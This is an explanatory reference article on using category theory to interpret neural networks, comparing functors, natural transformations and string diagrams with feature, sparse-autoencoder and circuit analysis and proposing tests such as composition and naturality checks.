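# Category theory as a framework for interpreting neural networks, compared with circuit and feature analysis

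## Categories, functors, features and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple steps. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that govern those steps, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Developers know exactly which operations a network performs but often have little idea what those operations accomplish together. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out by studying the weights and the activations, which are the numbers inside the network while it runs. Most researchers in the field describe their findings in terms of features, roughly the properties of the input that a network keeps track of, and circuits, groups of connected components that do an identifiable job.

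Category theory is older than circuit and feature analysis and comes from pure mathematics. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced it in the mid-20th century for their work in algebraic topology, and it has since become a general theory of processes and how they combine. A neural network combines many small processes, so some researchers have proposed category theory as the language for describing the internal workings of a trained network.

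### A clock and a plane

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. When one arrow ends where another begins, the two compose into a single arrow. Every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it composes with unchanged. Composing a chain of three arrows gives the same result whichever neighbouring pair is composed first. Sets and the functions between them form a category, as do vector spaces (spaces of lists of numbers) and the linear maps between them.

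A 12-hour clock gives a category with one object, the dial, and twelve arrows from the dial to itself, "add 0" to "add 11". Composing two arrows means doing one after the other and dropping any full turn of twelve hours, so "add 3" followed by "add 4" is "add 7", and "add 9" followed by "add 5" is "add 2". The identity is "add 0". Every arrow has an inverse, which undoes it, as "add 7" undoes "add 5". This structure is a group, which *Category theory for scientists (Old version)* (2013) describes as a category with one object in which every arrow has an inverse.

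A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves identities and composition. *Categorification of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (2023) gives the condition on composition as

F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f),

where g ∘ f means "first f, then g". To build a functor out of the clock, send the dial to the plane and send "add n" to a clockwise rotation of the plane through 30n degrees. "Add 3" becomes a rotation through 90 degrees and "add 4" one through 120. Together they make 210 degrees, which is the rotation for "add 7", as the equation requires. One can follow a single point to see it. The top of the dial, at (0, 1), moves to (1, 0) under the first rotation and to about (−0.5, −0.87) under the second, and that is where the 7 sits.

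The equation rules out some assignments. If each hour gets 25 degrees instead of 30, "add 9" followed by "add 5" turns the plane through 225 + 125 = 350 degrees, while "add 2" turns it through 50, so this assignment is not a functor. But the equation also allows assignments that lose information. It holds at 60 degrees per hour, although "add 6" then becomes a full turn, which is the same rotation as "add 0". It even holds if all twelve arrows go to "do not rotate". The 30-degree version is what *Notes on Category Theory with examples from basic mathematics* (2019) calls a faithful representation, meaning one that loses no information. Faithfulness is an extra requirement that not every functor meets.

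So far the functor translates movements only. It leaves open where each hour sits. Let p be the map that places hour h on the circle, 30h degrees clockwise from the top. Starting from 2 o'clock, there are two ways to end up at a point in the plane:

- add 3 to get 5, then place 5 on the circle, at 150 degrees
- place 2 on the circle, at 60 degrees, then rotate by 90, which also gives 150 degrees.

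The two routes can be drawn as the sides of a square. A square commutes if both routes from the same start to the same end give the same result, and this one does for every hour and every "add n".

A natural transformation is a family of maps from one functor to another that makes every associated square commute. In the example, one functor sends the dial to the set of twelve hours, on which the arrows act by addition. The other sends it to the set of points in the plane, on which the arrows act by rotation. The clock has only one object, so the family has only one map, p. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (2023) gives a more general form of the same equation, η(a ∗ w) = a ∗ η(w), where w is a state of the world, a is an action and η is the map into the representation. The equation means that acting and then representing gives the same result as representing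 and then acting.

Naturality fails if the dial is misprinted with the 5 and the 6 swapped. From 2 o'clock, the first route then ends at 180 degrees, while the second still ends at 150. The rotations still compose correctly, so the functor is intact.

If the category has more than one object, the family has more than one member. List reversal, for example, has one version for lists of words and another for lists of numbers. Replacing each word in the list "cat, horse" by its length and then reversing gives 5, 3, and so does reversing first and then taking lengths. The order of the two steps makes no difference, whatever function is applied to the entries.

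If the activations of a network take the place of the plane, both equations become things a researcher can measure.

### Drawing a two-layer network

Neural networks run many processes in parallel as well as in sequence. A plain category describes only processes that run in sequence, while a monoidal category also describes those that run in parallel. For example, if f turns 3 into 6 and g turns 5 into 25, then running f and g in parallel turns the pair (3, 5) into (6, 25).

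One law relates sequential and parallel composition. Running f₁ beside f₂ and then g₁ beside g₂ must give the same result as running "f₁ then g₁" beside "f₂ then g₂". Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023) verify this for ordinary functions in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists*, showing that both map (x₁, x₂) to (g₁(f₁(x₁)), g₂(f₂(x₂))).

Laws of this sort let one leave out the brackets and draw the whole composite as a string diagram, in which wires stand for types of data and boxes for processes. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) read such diagrams from the bottom up in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*. In their convention, a network with two inputs, two neurons in its first layer and one in its second has two wires entering at the bottom, one per input. Each wire forks at a dot, which stands for copying a number. One branch of each fork runs into box a and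 the other into box b, so two wires cross. Boxes a and b stand next to each other and make up the first layer. A wire runs from each of them into box c, the second layer, and a single wire leaves c at the top.

To specify what the network computes, we must add a function to each box in the drawing. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Let a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and let c be a plain weighted sum of a and b. The table lists three choices for c.

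| Inputs | a | b | c = a − 2b | c = a − b | c = b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first choice yields "exactly one of the two", the second "at least one" and the third "both". All three networks have the same wiring. The wiring is the syntax of the network and the functions in the boxes are its semantics. Ordinary training changes the functions but not the wiring.

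A functor again connects syntax to semantics. It sends each wire to a set of possible values, each box to a function, and each larger diagram to the composite of the functions inside it. Piedeleu and Zanasi point out that one only has to choose functions for the individual boxes, because the functor condition then determines the meaning of every diagram built from them. A string diagram together with such a functor is a compositional model. The boxes may also represent matrices or probability channels, which turn an input into a distribution over outputs.

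Two different wirings can also compute the same function. Piedeleu and Zanasi give the example f(g(x), g(x), y). One diagram copies x and applies g to each copy, while another applies g once and copies the result. Both have the same algebraic expression, although the first computes g twice. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know how a network arrives at an output as well as what the output is.

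A string diagram still doesn't give its parts meaning in the everyday sense. A wire in an image model might stand for brightness, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright, but Tull and colleagues stress that someone has to supply such labels separately. In a neural network, usually only the inputs and outputs have labels, and feature analysis is largely an attempt to find labels for the wires in between.

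### Features

One way to interpret a network is to label single neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a hypothetical neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. The label "blue" is fair if turning the neuron up or down also pushes the output towards or away from blue things. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, so much of the work has moved from single neurons to patterns across many neurons.

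A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers often take it to be a direction in the activations. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activity both to predict the concept and to be causally relevant to it. However, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count the nature of features among the most significant open questions in the field and call satisfying formal definitions "elusive".

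The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that features are directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, "blue" is the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the activations on some input are (3, 4). The strength of "blue" on that input is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Adding twice the direction to the activations changes them to (4.2, 5.6) and raises the strength to 7. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now behave as if the input had more blue. When several features are present, the activations are the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its strength. A strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and a weak version covers only some.

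Superposition is the further hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. On the clock dial, for example, three features could fit into a plane if their directions pointed to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. The multiply-and-add rule would then give the strength of each.

- If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A network that ignores negative readings gets the right answer.
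- If the first two are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right features show up, at half strength.
- If all three are active, their directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), exactly as if none were.

The arrangement works as long as the features are rarely active at the same time. It also produces polysemantic neurons, since the neuron for the vertical axis responds to all three features. However, Barez and colleagues note that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, and that the presence of polysemantic neurons does not by itself show that superposition caused them.

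A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to undo superposition. It rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activations h into a list of strengths z, most of them zero. A decoder D multiplies each strength by its direction and adds up the results. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many inputs:

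‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the strengths, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how much sparsity counts. The penalty uses these values rather than the number of active directions because that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Designers usually fix the length of every dictionary direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening all the directions to compensate.

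On the dial, the dictionary would hold the directions to 12, 4 and 8. An encoder could read off the three strengths and set negative ones to zero. It would get the strengths 1, 0 and 0 from the activations (0, 1), and the decoder would return (0, 1) exactly. When the first two features are active together, the encoder would get 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the reconstruction would be half the correct length.

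### Circuits and interventions

A list of features doesn't show how a network computes one feature from another. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. In the standard example, which Barez and colleagues also use, a language model should continue the sequence A B C A B with C. The model processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention heads move information between positions. In a small model, two heads are enough to produce the C. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about the B before it. An induction head at the final B then finds that position and retrieves C.

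Circuits of this kind describe a task in general, whereas an attribution graph describes a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, and the weight of each edge is the direct contribution of one feature to another. Suppose that on the prompt "The sky is", the feature "sky" has strength 2, and the direction it writes into the network overlaps by 0.4 with the direction the feature "blue" reads from. The contribution is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If "sky" writes again at a later layer with an overlap of 0.1, that adds 0.2, and the edge's weight becomes 1.0.

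In a real model, attention also has to carry the output of the first feature to the position of the second. The method that Barez and colleagues describe holds the attention pattern fixed at its values for that prompt. The method also works on a replacement model, in which sparse features replace some of the original components, so the graph can be no more accurate than the replacement model.

Circuits and attribution graphs are hypotheses about causes, and researchers test them by altering activations while the network runs. An interchange intervention replaces some of a network's activations on one input with their values on another. For example, a network might add three numbers on a 12-hour clock, and researchers might suspect that a group of neurons holds the sum of the first two. For the input 3, 4, 2, that sum is 7 and the output is 9. For the input 5, 6, 1, the sum is 11. The researchers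 copy those neurons' values from the second run into the first and let the computation continue. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 11 + 2, which is 1 on the clock. If the output stays at 9, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

This is a stricter test of a hypothesis than switching the neurons off. A damaged output shows only that the neurons matter somehow, whereas here the hypothesis must predict the exact output. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network when interventions on it give the same results as the corresponding interventions on the network.

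### What category theory might add

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the descriptions. The categorical approach follows much the same steps. A circuit already looks like a diagram of boxes and wires, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) treats both features and mechanisms as pieces of syntax. Translating from one vocabulary to the other is therefore not hard, and the dispute is about how useful the translation is.

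Category theory could yield predictions if it led researchers to equations that a trained network might not satisfy and that they would not otherwise have thought to check. It could also yield methods, such as a procedure for dividing a network into better parts. Or it could provide only notation, in which case every categorical statement about a network can be rewritten in ordinary algebra without loss.

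Gauderis and colleagues claim that without a formal framework, nobody can objectively verify, compare or combine mechanistic explanations. They also warn that after a bad decomposition, correct descriptions of all the parts can still fail to explain the whole. Sharkey and colleagues also want firmer foundations, but the candidates they discuss are formal theories of causality and theories of why networks generalise to new inputs, rather than category theory.

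The clock example tends to support the sceptics. A rotation of 90 degrees followed by one of 120 degrees gives a rotation of 210 degrees, which a student can check without knowing what a functor is. Gauderis and colleagues concede that any model can be put into compositional form, and that doing so is useful only with a specific goal.

On the other hand, notation sometimes becomes a method. Piedeleu and Zanasi cite quantum computing, where a diagrammatic language called the ZX-calculus is now the basis for state-of-the-art algorithms that optimise quantum circuits. That success does not automatically carry over to trained networks, because researchers already know the parts of a quantum circuit and what they mean, but are still trying to find this out for trained networks.

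## What a categorical account of a network claims, and how to test it

Tull and colleagues formally define a compositional model starting from a signature, which lists the types of wire, the boxes that can connect them and any equations between diagrams that the boxes must satisfy. All the diagrams built from the signature form the structure category. A functor maps this category to the semantics category, which consists of concrete processes.

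One of their examples uses the season to predict how slippery the floor outside a house will be. Of its four boxes, one turns the season into a sprinkler setting, another turns it into an average rainfall, a third combines sprinkler and rain into wetness, and the last turns wetness into slipperiness. The functor sends the season to a set of four values, the sprinkler to the set {0, 1} and the other wires to the real numbers, and it assigns a function to every box.

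Someone has to supply the labels separately. Together they form an interpretation, a further map from the model to what Tull and colleagues call "human-friendly" terms. Its abstract part labels wires and boxes, and its concrete part labels values, such as "off" for 0 on the sprinkler wire. An interpretation may leave some of these unlabelled. If it covers every wire and every box, Tull and colleagues call the model "compositionally interpretable".

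Almost any trained network meets this definition. If the signature contains no equations, any choice of functions for the boxes gives a valid functor. The interpretation adds little constraint. Tull and colleagues consider requiring the interpretation to be a functor too, so that the meaning of a composite would follow from the meanings of its parts, but decide against it because the human terms for most models do not obviously form a category. A researcher can therefore give every box a plausible label and still be wrong about what the boxes do together. The definition yields a testable statement about a network only if someone adds equations or requires the labels to compose.

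A diagram of a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, can show how the network is built without explaining what its parts mean. In Tull and colleagues' diagram, one box turns words into vectors, another adds information about their positions, and a row of attention heads follows, then an ordinary feed-forward network. Each head consists of smaller boxes: linear maps, a box that compares all pairs of positions, one that turns the comparisons into weights, and one that applies the weights. The diagram is simplified and shows only the encoder, the part that reads the input, but the same approach works for the whole architecture. Tull and colleagues concede that only the input words come with a meaning. Someone would still have to find meanings for the attention heads and the spaces between them.

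They accept that a rich set of labels found after training would make a transformer compositionally interpretable, but they consider this unlikely because training does not particularly favor human concepts. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also encourages a network to spread information over many neurons. This spreading is a problem for labels on single neurons, but less of a problem for features defined as directions, which can run across a whole layer.

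### Explaining an output with a diagram

Tull and colleagues describe three ways in which a diagram with labels can explain what a model does.

An argument that one variable cannot influence another uses only the wiring of the diagram. In the floor model, no path leads from the sprinkler to the rain, so changing the sprinkler cannot change the rain. This can be written as an equation: the model with every output except the rain discarded equals a process that does not depend on the sprinkler. In a fully connected network, every input has a path to every output, so the diagram rules nothing out. In language models that read from left to right, a later word cannot affect the activations at earlier positions. This constraint comes from the architecture and holds before any training.

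Diagram surgery replaces a piece of the diagram and compares the results. For example, one could fix the sprinkler at "off" and see whether the model still predicts a slippery floor in autumn. Interventions on causal models and interchange interventions on networks are special cases. Surgery is possible on any model, but Tull and colleagues count it as an explanation only if both the old piece and the new one have an interpretation.

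Rewriting uses equations between diagrams to prove that a model must give a certain output. One example is a model that builds a diagram from the grammar of a text. In the text, Bob is in the kitchen, Claire is in the garden and Alice follows Bob. The question is where Alice is. Suppose the diagram's boxes satisfy two equations, one that puts a person who follows another in the same place as that person, and one that makes a "where" question return the place. Substituting one side of each equation for the other then turns the whole diagram into the answer "kitchen".

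Combining the equations does not always give a valid conclusion. Tull and colleagues imagine a language model that treats employed homeowners as reliable and gives loans to reliable applicants. For a typical black-box model, it does not follow that the model gives loans to employed homeowners, because the two observations concern inputs of different lengths and nothing in the diagram connects the model's behaviour on one with its behaviour on the other. The conclusion does follow for a model that reads one word at a time and keeps a single running state. If that state is nearly the same after "employed homeowner" as after "reliable", the later steps have nearly the same starting point in both cases.

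Rewriting gives the strongest explanations of the three but has the least evidence. Tull and colleagues call it speculative and say that its use in practice "remains to be demonstrated". They say a designer could build equations into the model, training could encourage them through the loss function, or researchers could discover them in the finished model. Only a discovered equation would reveal something about a network that nobody designed to satisfy it.

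### Three claims of different strength

Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023) described learning in categorical terms in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*. Their abstract learning agent has a box that takes an input and parameters and produces a prediction and an explanation. A second box compares the prediction with the desired answer and updates the parameters, and a loop returns them to the first box. They define an explanation as a set of sentences in some formal language, such as "if it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane", or as a model of such sentences in the logician's sense.

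Barbiero and colleagues believe that this formalism can potentially cover any known learning process. It covers ordinary networks, transformers and searches in which the architecture changes at every step. But a formalism that fits every network cannot distinguish those with intelligible internals from those without. The definition of an explanation does not require the sentence about planes to match what the network computes, or even to be true. Barbiero and colleagues also say in the abstract that the framework promotes the ethical and secure deployment of AI, but generality alone does not support that claim.

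The literature contains at least three claims that are easy to run together:

- Any network can be written categorically.
- Writing networks this way helps researchers compare explanations.
- Trained networks contain structure that obeys categorical equations.

Any network can be written as a categorical diagram, and no experiment is needed to show this. It is as true of a network with random weights as of a trained one.

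Whether the notation helps researchers compare explanations depends more on the researchers than on the networks. Tull and colleagues offer one tool for comparison, called refinement. A fine diagram refines a coarse one if a functor replaces each coarse box with a piece of the fine diagram and the functions stay the same. This gives an exact sense in which two explanations of a behaviour can differ only in their level of detail. Refinement might prevent a few false disagreements, even if no trained network ever satisfied an interesting equation. The evidence that the notation helps would be that researchers who use it make fewer mistakes or settle disputes faster.

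Only the claim about structure in trained networks would be a discovery about weights. It can be true of one network and false of another with the same architecture. But an equation that also holds at random weights is a fact about the architecture or the inputs, not a result of training.

### Do the maps compose, and do the squares commute?

The five tests below come from this reference's own reading of the definitions, not from a published protocol. They concern composition, naturality, replacing parts with their descriptions, predicting unseen combinations, and finding something other methods miss with the same resources.

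For the composition test, a researcher chooses two changes to the input, a and b. The researcher fits a matrix M(a) that turns the activations on an input into the activations on the changed input, does the same for b, and fits a third matrix for "a, then b". The quantity to measure is the relative error

‖M(b)M(a) − M(a, then b)‖ / ‖M(a, then b)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Tull and colleagues have the exact version of this as an equation between diagrams, for models in which a group of symmetries acts on the wires. It would count against the account if the error were no smaller than in a control where no structure is present.

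One possible cause of a bad result is that no well-defined map exists for some change. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, points out that once such a map exists for every change, composition follows automatically. Suppose a network gives 12 o'clock and 1 o'clock the same activations but keeps all other hours distinct. Adding 1 to 12 o'clock gives 1 o'clock, and adding 1 to 1 o'clock gives 2 o'clock, which has different activations. No function of the activations can represent "add 1", because it would have to send the same point to two places.

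If the maps exist, a composition error means the fitted ones are poor approximations. The researcher may have allowed too narrow a class of maps or used too little data. Sun therefore compares the result of a chain of maps with the activations the network produces after both changes, and with the result of the single map fitted for both at once. Sun also checks whether the rest of the network still works on the transformed activations. In experiments with colour, a random map could score better than a correctly fitted one on a geometric measure even though it destroyed the downstream behaviour.

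The naturality test compares the world with the network. Let η(w) be the activations on an input w, and let a ∗ w be the input after change a. The quantity is

‖η(a ∗ w) − M(a)η(w)‖ / ‖η(a ∗ w) − η(w)‖,

with numerator and denominator averaged separately over inputs that the researcher did not use for fitting. The denominator is the distance that the activations really move. A map that does nothing scores exactly 1, so a score near 1 would count against the account.

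One does not have to check every change, because if the squares commute for a set of generating arrows, they also commute for every composite of those arrows. This is a lemma in *Learning with Category-Equivariant Representations for Human Activity Recognition* (2025). On the clock, "add 1" generates all the other changes. But the lemma assumes exact equations and maps that already compose. If a fitted "add 1" turns the plane one degree too far, applying it eleven times gives an error of eleven degrees, so it is safer to check some of the long composites directly.

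The same square can also link two systems. Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, uses it to compare brains with vision networks through a Naturality Violation Score. He acknowledges that the fitted maps are not strict functors, because nothing requires them to compose.

### The clock with fitting errors

Suppose a researcher has found a plane in a network's activations where the hours seem to lie on a circle. For each of the changes "add 3", "add 4" and "add 7", the researcher finds the clockwise rotation that best carries the activations for one hour to those for the later hour. The rotations are 92, 119 and 205 degrees, compared with ideal values of 90, 120 and 210.

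Doing "add 3" and then "add 4" turns the plane by 92 + 119 = 211 degrees, so the composite differs from the directly fitted "add 7" by 6 degrees. Two rotations that differ by an angle δ have a relative matrix error of 2 sin(δ/2), which here is 2 sin 3°, or about 0.105. A point at distance 1 from the centre therefore ends up about 0.105 away from where the direct map would put it.

An error of 10% can be harmless in a single step but build up over several. Neighbouring hours are 30 degrees apart, so an error of 6 degrees is only a fifth of an hour, and rounding to the nearest hour still gives the right answer. But "add 3" overshoots by 2 degrees each time, so after eight repetitions the error is 16 degrees, which is more than half an hour, and rounding gives the wrong answer.

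The composition error also doesn't show which map is inaccurate. The composite of the two short maps, at 211 degrees, is only 1 degree from the ideal, while the direct fit for "add 7" is 5 degrees off.

A more serious problem is that a network can get a better score by representing less. If a second network's activations barely change with the hour, the fits might come out at 1, 2 and 2 degrees. The composite then misses by 1 degree, and the relative error is about 0.017, about a sixth of the first network's. Dividing the error by the distance that the direct map moves a point makes the first network score better. That distance is 2 sin 102.5°, or about 1.95, for the first network and 2 sin 1°, or about 0.035, for the second, so the errors become 0.05 and 0.5. For the same reason, Sun requires a comparison with copying the activations unchanged.

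The composite could also match the direct fit by luck. If the three angles were unrelated, the composite would still land within 6 degrees of the direct fit one time in 30 (12 degrees out of 360), which is not very rare for someone who has looked at several layers and planes. In a shuffled control, the researcher randomly reassigns the hours to the activations and reruns the whole procedure, including the search for a good plane. Repeating this many times shows how often an error of 0.105 or less occurs by chance.

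Shuffling cannot show whether training produced the circle. If the inputs are pictures of a clock hand, the hours already lie on something like a circle, and random weights may preserve it. This happens with hues, which also form a circle. Sun found that an untrained network preserved the shape of the hue circle more purely than a trained one, with scores of 0.976 and 0.868. A researcher who tested only the trained network could easily have credited training with structure that existed before it.

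None of these controls helps much if the researcher may choose any map. If a network gives the twelve hours twelve different activations, however jumbled, the researcher can define "add 3" as a lookup table that sends the activations for each hour to the activations for three hours later, and define the other changes the same way. The tables compose perfectly, every square commutes, and both errors are zero. The errors are also zero after shuffling, because the tables are rebuilt from the new labels. A perfect score therefore shows only that the network has different activations for different hours.

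Requiring the maps to be linear does not always restrict them enough. In a plane, a linear map has four adjustable numbers and has to fit twelve points with two coordinates each, so an exact fit is unlikely to happen by chance. In a layer with a thousand neurons, the twelve activations will often be linearly independent, and then some matrix can reproduce any lookup table on them exactly. A rotation of a plane has just one adjustable number, which is why the clock example is informative. The researcher also has to fix the class of maps before seeing the results, since otherwise they could keep enlarging it until the test passes. Tests of whole algorithms have the same problem, because a theorem shows that unrestricted maps can match any algorithm to any network under mild assumptions.

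### Replacing parts and recombining them

The composition and naturality tests concern changes to the input. A categorical account of a circuit also assigns a role to every part, which can be tested with a method based on diagram surgery. Researchers can replace a part with a small program that does what the account says the part does, run the network, and measure how much of the original behaviour remains.

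Here too, the result needs to be compared with a baseline. Suppose the network gives the same answer as before on 98% of inputs after the replacement, and on 97% when the part is simply deleted. The description has then recovered only one of the three percentage points lost by deletion. Without this comparison, almost any description of an unimportant part would score well.

The test must also replace all the parts at once. If every program matched its part exactly, the functor condition would guarantee that the whole network behaved as before, but this guarantee doesn't hold for approximate programs. Suppose ten parts run one after the other and each program introduces an error of at most 0.02. If no part enlarges the errors it receives, the total error is at most 0.2. If each part can double them, the upper limit is 0.02 × 1,023, or about 20, which is useless as a guarantee. Tull and colleagues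 face the same difficulty with approximate rewriting, and say that it needs a measure of error that composition respects.

If the descriptions pass when tested one at a time but fail when tested together, that would count against the account. The parts may have exchanged information that no description mentioned.

Knowing the parts should also let us predict how they behave in combinations that nobody has tried. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) makes this precise for texts. The compositional closure of a set of texts contains every text one can build from the same parts by the same rules. If the set consists of "Alice moved to the park" and "Bob grabbed the milk", the closure also contains "Bob moved to the park". A model generalises compositionally if being right on the original set ensures that it is right on the closure.

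Passing such a test is evidence about a model's behaviour, but it may not show how the model works internally. Duneau calls a model syntactically compositional if it factors through known parts, so that one can study each part separately. A model is semantically compositional if it implements a function that could be factored this way, even if nobody has access to the factors. An ordinary neural network could be semantically compositional even though its neurons and layers correspond to nothing in the grammar.

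To test an account of the internals, one would describe the parts using some combinations, then predict the network's activations or outputs on others. The prediction error is measured against what the network does, not the correct answer. If the network gets "Bob moved to the park" wrong, a good account should predict the mistake. For comparison, one can predict that the network will treat each new combination like the most similar old one. If the categorical account does no better than that, its parts are probably not the parts the network uses.

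How fair this test is depends on the text used. Duneau deliberately leaves out idioms and words whose meaning depends on context, because their meaning does not follow from their parts in any simple way. Ordinary text contains such expressions, so a prediction could fail there even if the account is correct.

### The same budget without categories

An account could pass all four of these tests without category theory contributing anything, since ordinary algebra is enough to check every equation in them. The remaining test is whether researchers using category theory find something they would miss if they put the same effort into circuit and feature analysis.

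One way to run the test would be to give two teams the same network and the same amount of working hours, computing time and adjustable parameters. One team would start from categorical equations, and the other could use any other method. Both would write down their predictions before intervening on the network. The measure would be the number of confirmed predictions that only the categorical team made. If that number were zero, or if the team needed more resources to reach it, the result would count against category theory as a method, although the structure that both teams found would still be real. The resources compared could include description length, the number of bits it takes to write down an explanation together with its errors.

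A categorical account deserves credit for a finding if it led someone to look for it, even though the finding can always be restated in ordinary algebra afterwards. So far the composition and naturality tests are not clear examples of this. Sun sets up the composition test with groups and semigroups, which mathematicians and physicists routinely use without category theory. Kamitani credits category theory with inspiring the naturality score, but earlier work by Lenc and Vedaldi, which Sun cites, tested much the same square under the name of equivariance. They fitted linear maps to a network's activations and scored how well the maps commuted with changes to the image.

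## Theory about architectures, training and text

Lenc and Vedaldi looked for equivariance in trained networks. The largest categorical theory of neural networks also starts from equivariance, but it describes how to build a network that is equivariant whatever its weights are. Like this theory, most categorical work on neural networks concerns design, training or text rather than what a particular network has learned. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (Crescenzi, 2024) surveys part of this work in four chapters, which cover gradient-based learning, links between classical computer science and network architectures, learning functors, and detailed diagrams of architectures. The survey leaves out categorical approaches to explainable AI.

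Such work can still be relevant to interpretation if it limits what a trained network can contain. A useful test for each theorem is therefore whether it would hold equally for a network with random weights.

### From symmetries to lists

In *Position*, Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) argue that no existing theory connects two ways of describing a network well enough. One is to state constraints that the network must satisfy, for example that shifting an image shifts the output by the same amount. The other is to list the operations it performs. They propose a theory called categorical deep learning to connect the two.

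Their smallest example is an image with two pixels, whose only symmetry is to swap them. A linear layer turns the brightnesses x₁ and x₂ into two outputs, ax₁ + bx₂ and cx₁ + dx₂. Equivariance means that the order of swapping and applying the layer makes no difference:

- swapping first gives (ax₂ + bx₁, cx₂ + dx₁)
- swapping last gives (cx₁ + dx₂, ax₁ + bx₂).

The two agree for every image only if b = c and a = d. This constraint leaves the layer with two free weights instead of four. For pixels arranged in a ring, by the same argument, each row of the weight matrix must be a shifted copy of the row above. A layer with this structure is a convolutional layer, the standard building block of image networks. With 12 pixels, it has 12 free weights instead of 144.

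To generalise this, Gavranović and colleagues describe a group action as a map that takes a group element and a data point to a new data point. A set with such a map is an example of an algebra. For a group action, the map must also respect identities and composition. A homomorphism is a function f from one algebra to another that gives the same result whether f is applied before or after the algebras' maps. For group actions, this condition is equivariance, the commuting square from the clock example.

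The definition still works if something other than a group element and a data point goes into the map. For lists, the input is either nothing or an item together with a result so far. An algebra then consists of a starting value r₀ and a rule r₁ for taking in one more item. A homomorphism f from lists to this algebra has to satisfy

f(empty list) = r₀ and f(h followed by t) = r₁(h, f(t)),

where h is the first item and t the rest of the list. If the starting value is 0 and the rule is addition on a 12-hour clock, the list 9, 5 gives 9 + (5 + 0), which is 2. Each choice of r₀ and r₁ allows exactly one such f, which programmers call a fold. Putting an item at the front of a list is not a group action, so the older theory based on symmetry does not cover this case.

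A fold becomes a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence item by item while keeping a running state, once r₀ and r₁ depend on trainable weights p:

f(p, h followed by t) = r₁(p, h, f(p, t)).

Every step uses the same weights p. Composing two parametrised functions would normally give two separate sets of weights, so sharing weights requires an operation that copies one set into both places. Gavranović and colleagues prove that the algebras they use for whole networks always come with operations for copying and deleting weights, so weight sharing follows from the definition without a separate assumption. A more general correspondence between single steps and the full networks they generate remains a conjecture.

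These results hold for all weights p, so a recurrent network with random weights is as much a fold as a trained one. Gavranović and colleagues hope that the framework will eventually let designers specify the kinds of argument a network can use to reach its conclusions, and they see it as a path to "verifiable AI". The theorems are still far from that goal, because choosing an algebra fixes the order in which the network combines its inputs, but what the running state represents still depends on p.

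### Backpropagation and circuit diagrams

Backpropagation works backwards from a network's error to calculate how to change each weight. Fong and colleagues described it as a functor in 2019, and *Topos Theory for Generative AI and LLMs* (Mahadevan, 2025) restates their account. In their account, a learner consists of a set of possible weights and three functions: the implementation, which computes an output; the update, which changes the weights; and the request, which passes a target back to whatever produced the input.

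Suppose two learners are connected in sequence, and each multiplies its input by one weight, 2 for the first and 3 for the second. On input 1, the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 6, while the correct answer is 5. The error is half the squared difference between the final output and the correct answer.

1. The derivative of the error with respect to the second learner's input is (6 − 5) × 3 = 3. Its request is therefore 2 − 3 = −1.
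2. The first learner treats −1 as its target. The derivative of its own error with respect to its weight is (2 + 1) × 1 = 3.
3. Treating the two as a single network and applying the chain rule gives (6 − 5) × 3 × 1, which is also 3.

With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.7 and 2.8, and the output moves from 6 to 4.76.

The theorem is that composing two functions and then making a learner gives the same result as making a learner from each and composing the learners. It assumes differentiable functions, a fixed step size and an error function whose derivative can be inverted in a suitable sense. It holds at random weights, where training usually starts. But it describes a single update and does not establish what thousands of updates will produce.

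Neural circuit diagrams are string diagrams for architectures. Crescenzi lists them among the diagrams that can contain all the detail needed for implementation. Such a diagram specifies the program to run, whatever the weights are.

Diagrams can also help with algorithm design, because a drawing without brackets leaves the order of computation open. Attention without the softmax function multiplies three matrices, the queries Q, the transposed keys Kᵀ and the values V. For 1,000 tokens and 64 numbers per token, computing (QKᵀ)V takes 128 million multiplications, while Q(KᵀV) takes about 8 million and gives the same result. The results match because matrix multiplication is associative, a fact one can use without a diagram. Ordinary attention cannot be reordered this way, because it applies softmax between the two products to turn the scores QKᵀ into positive weights that add up to 1.

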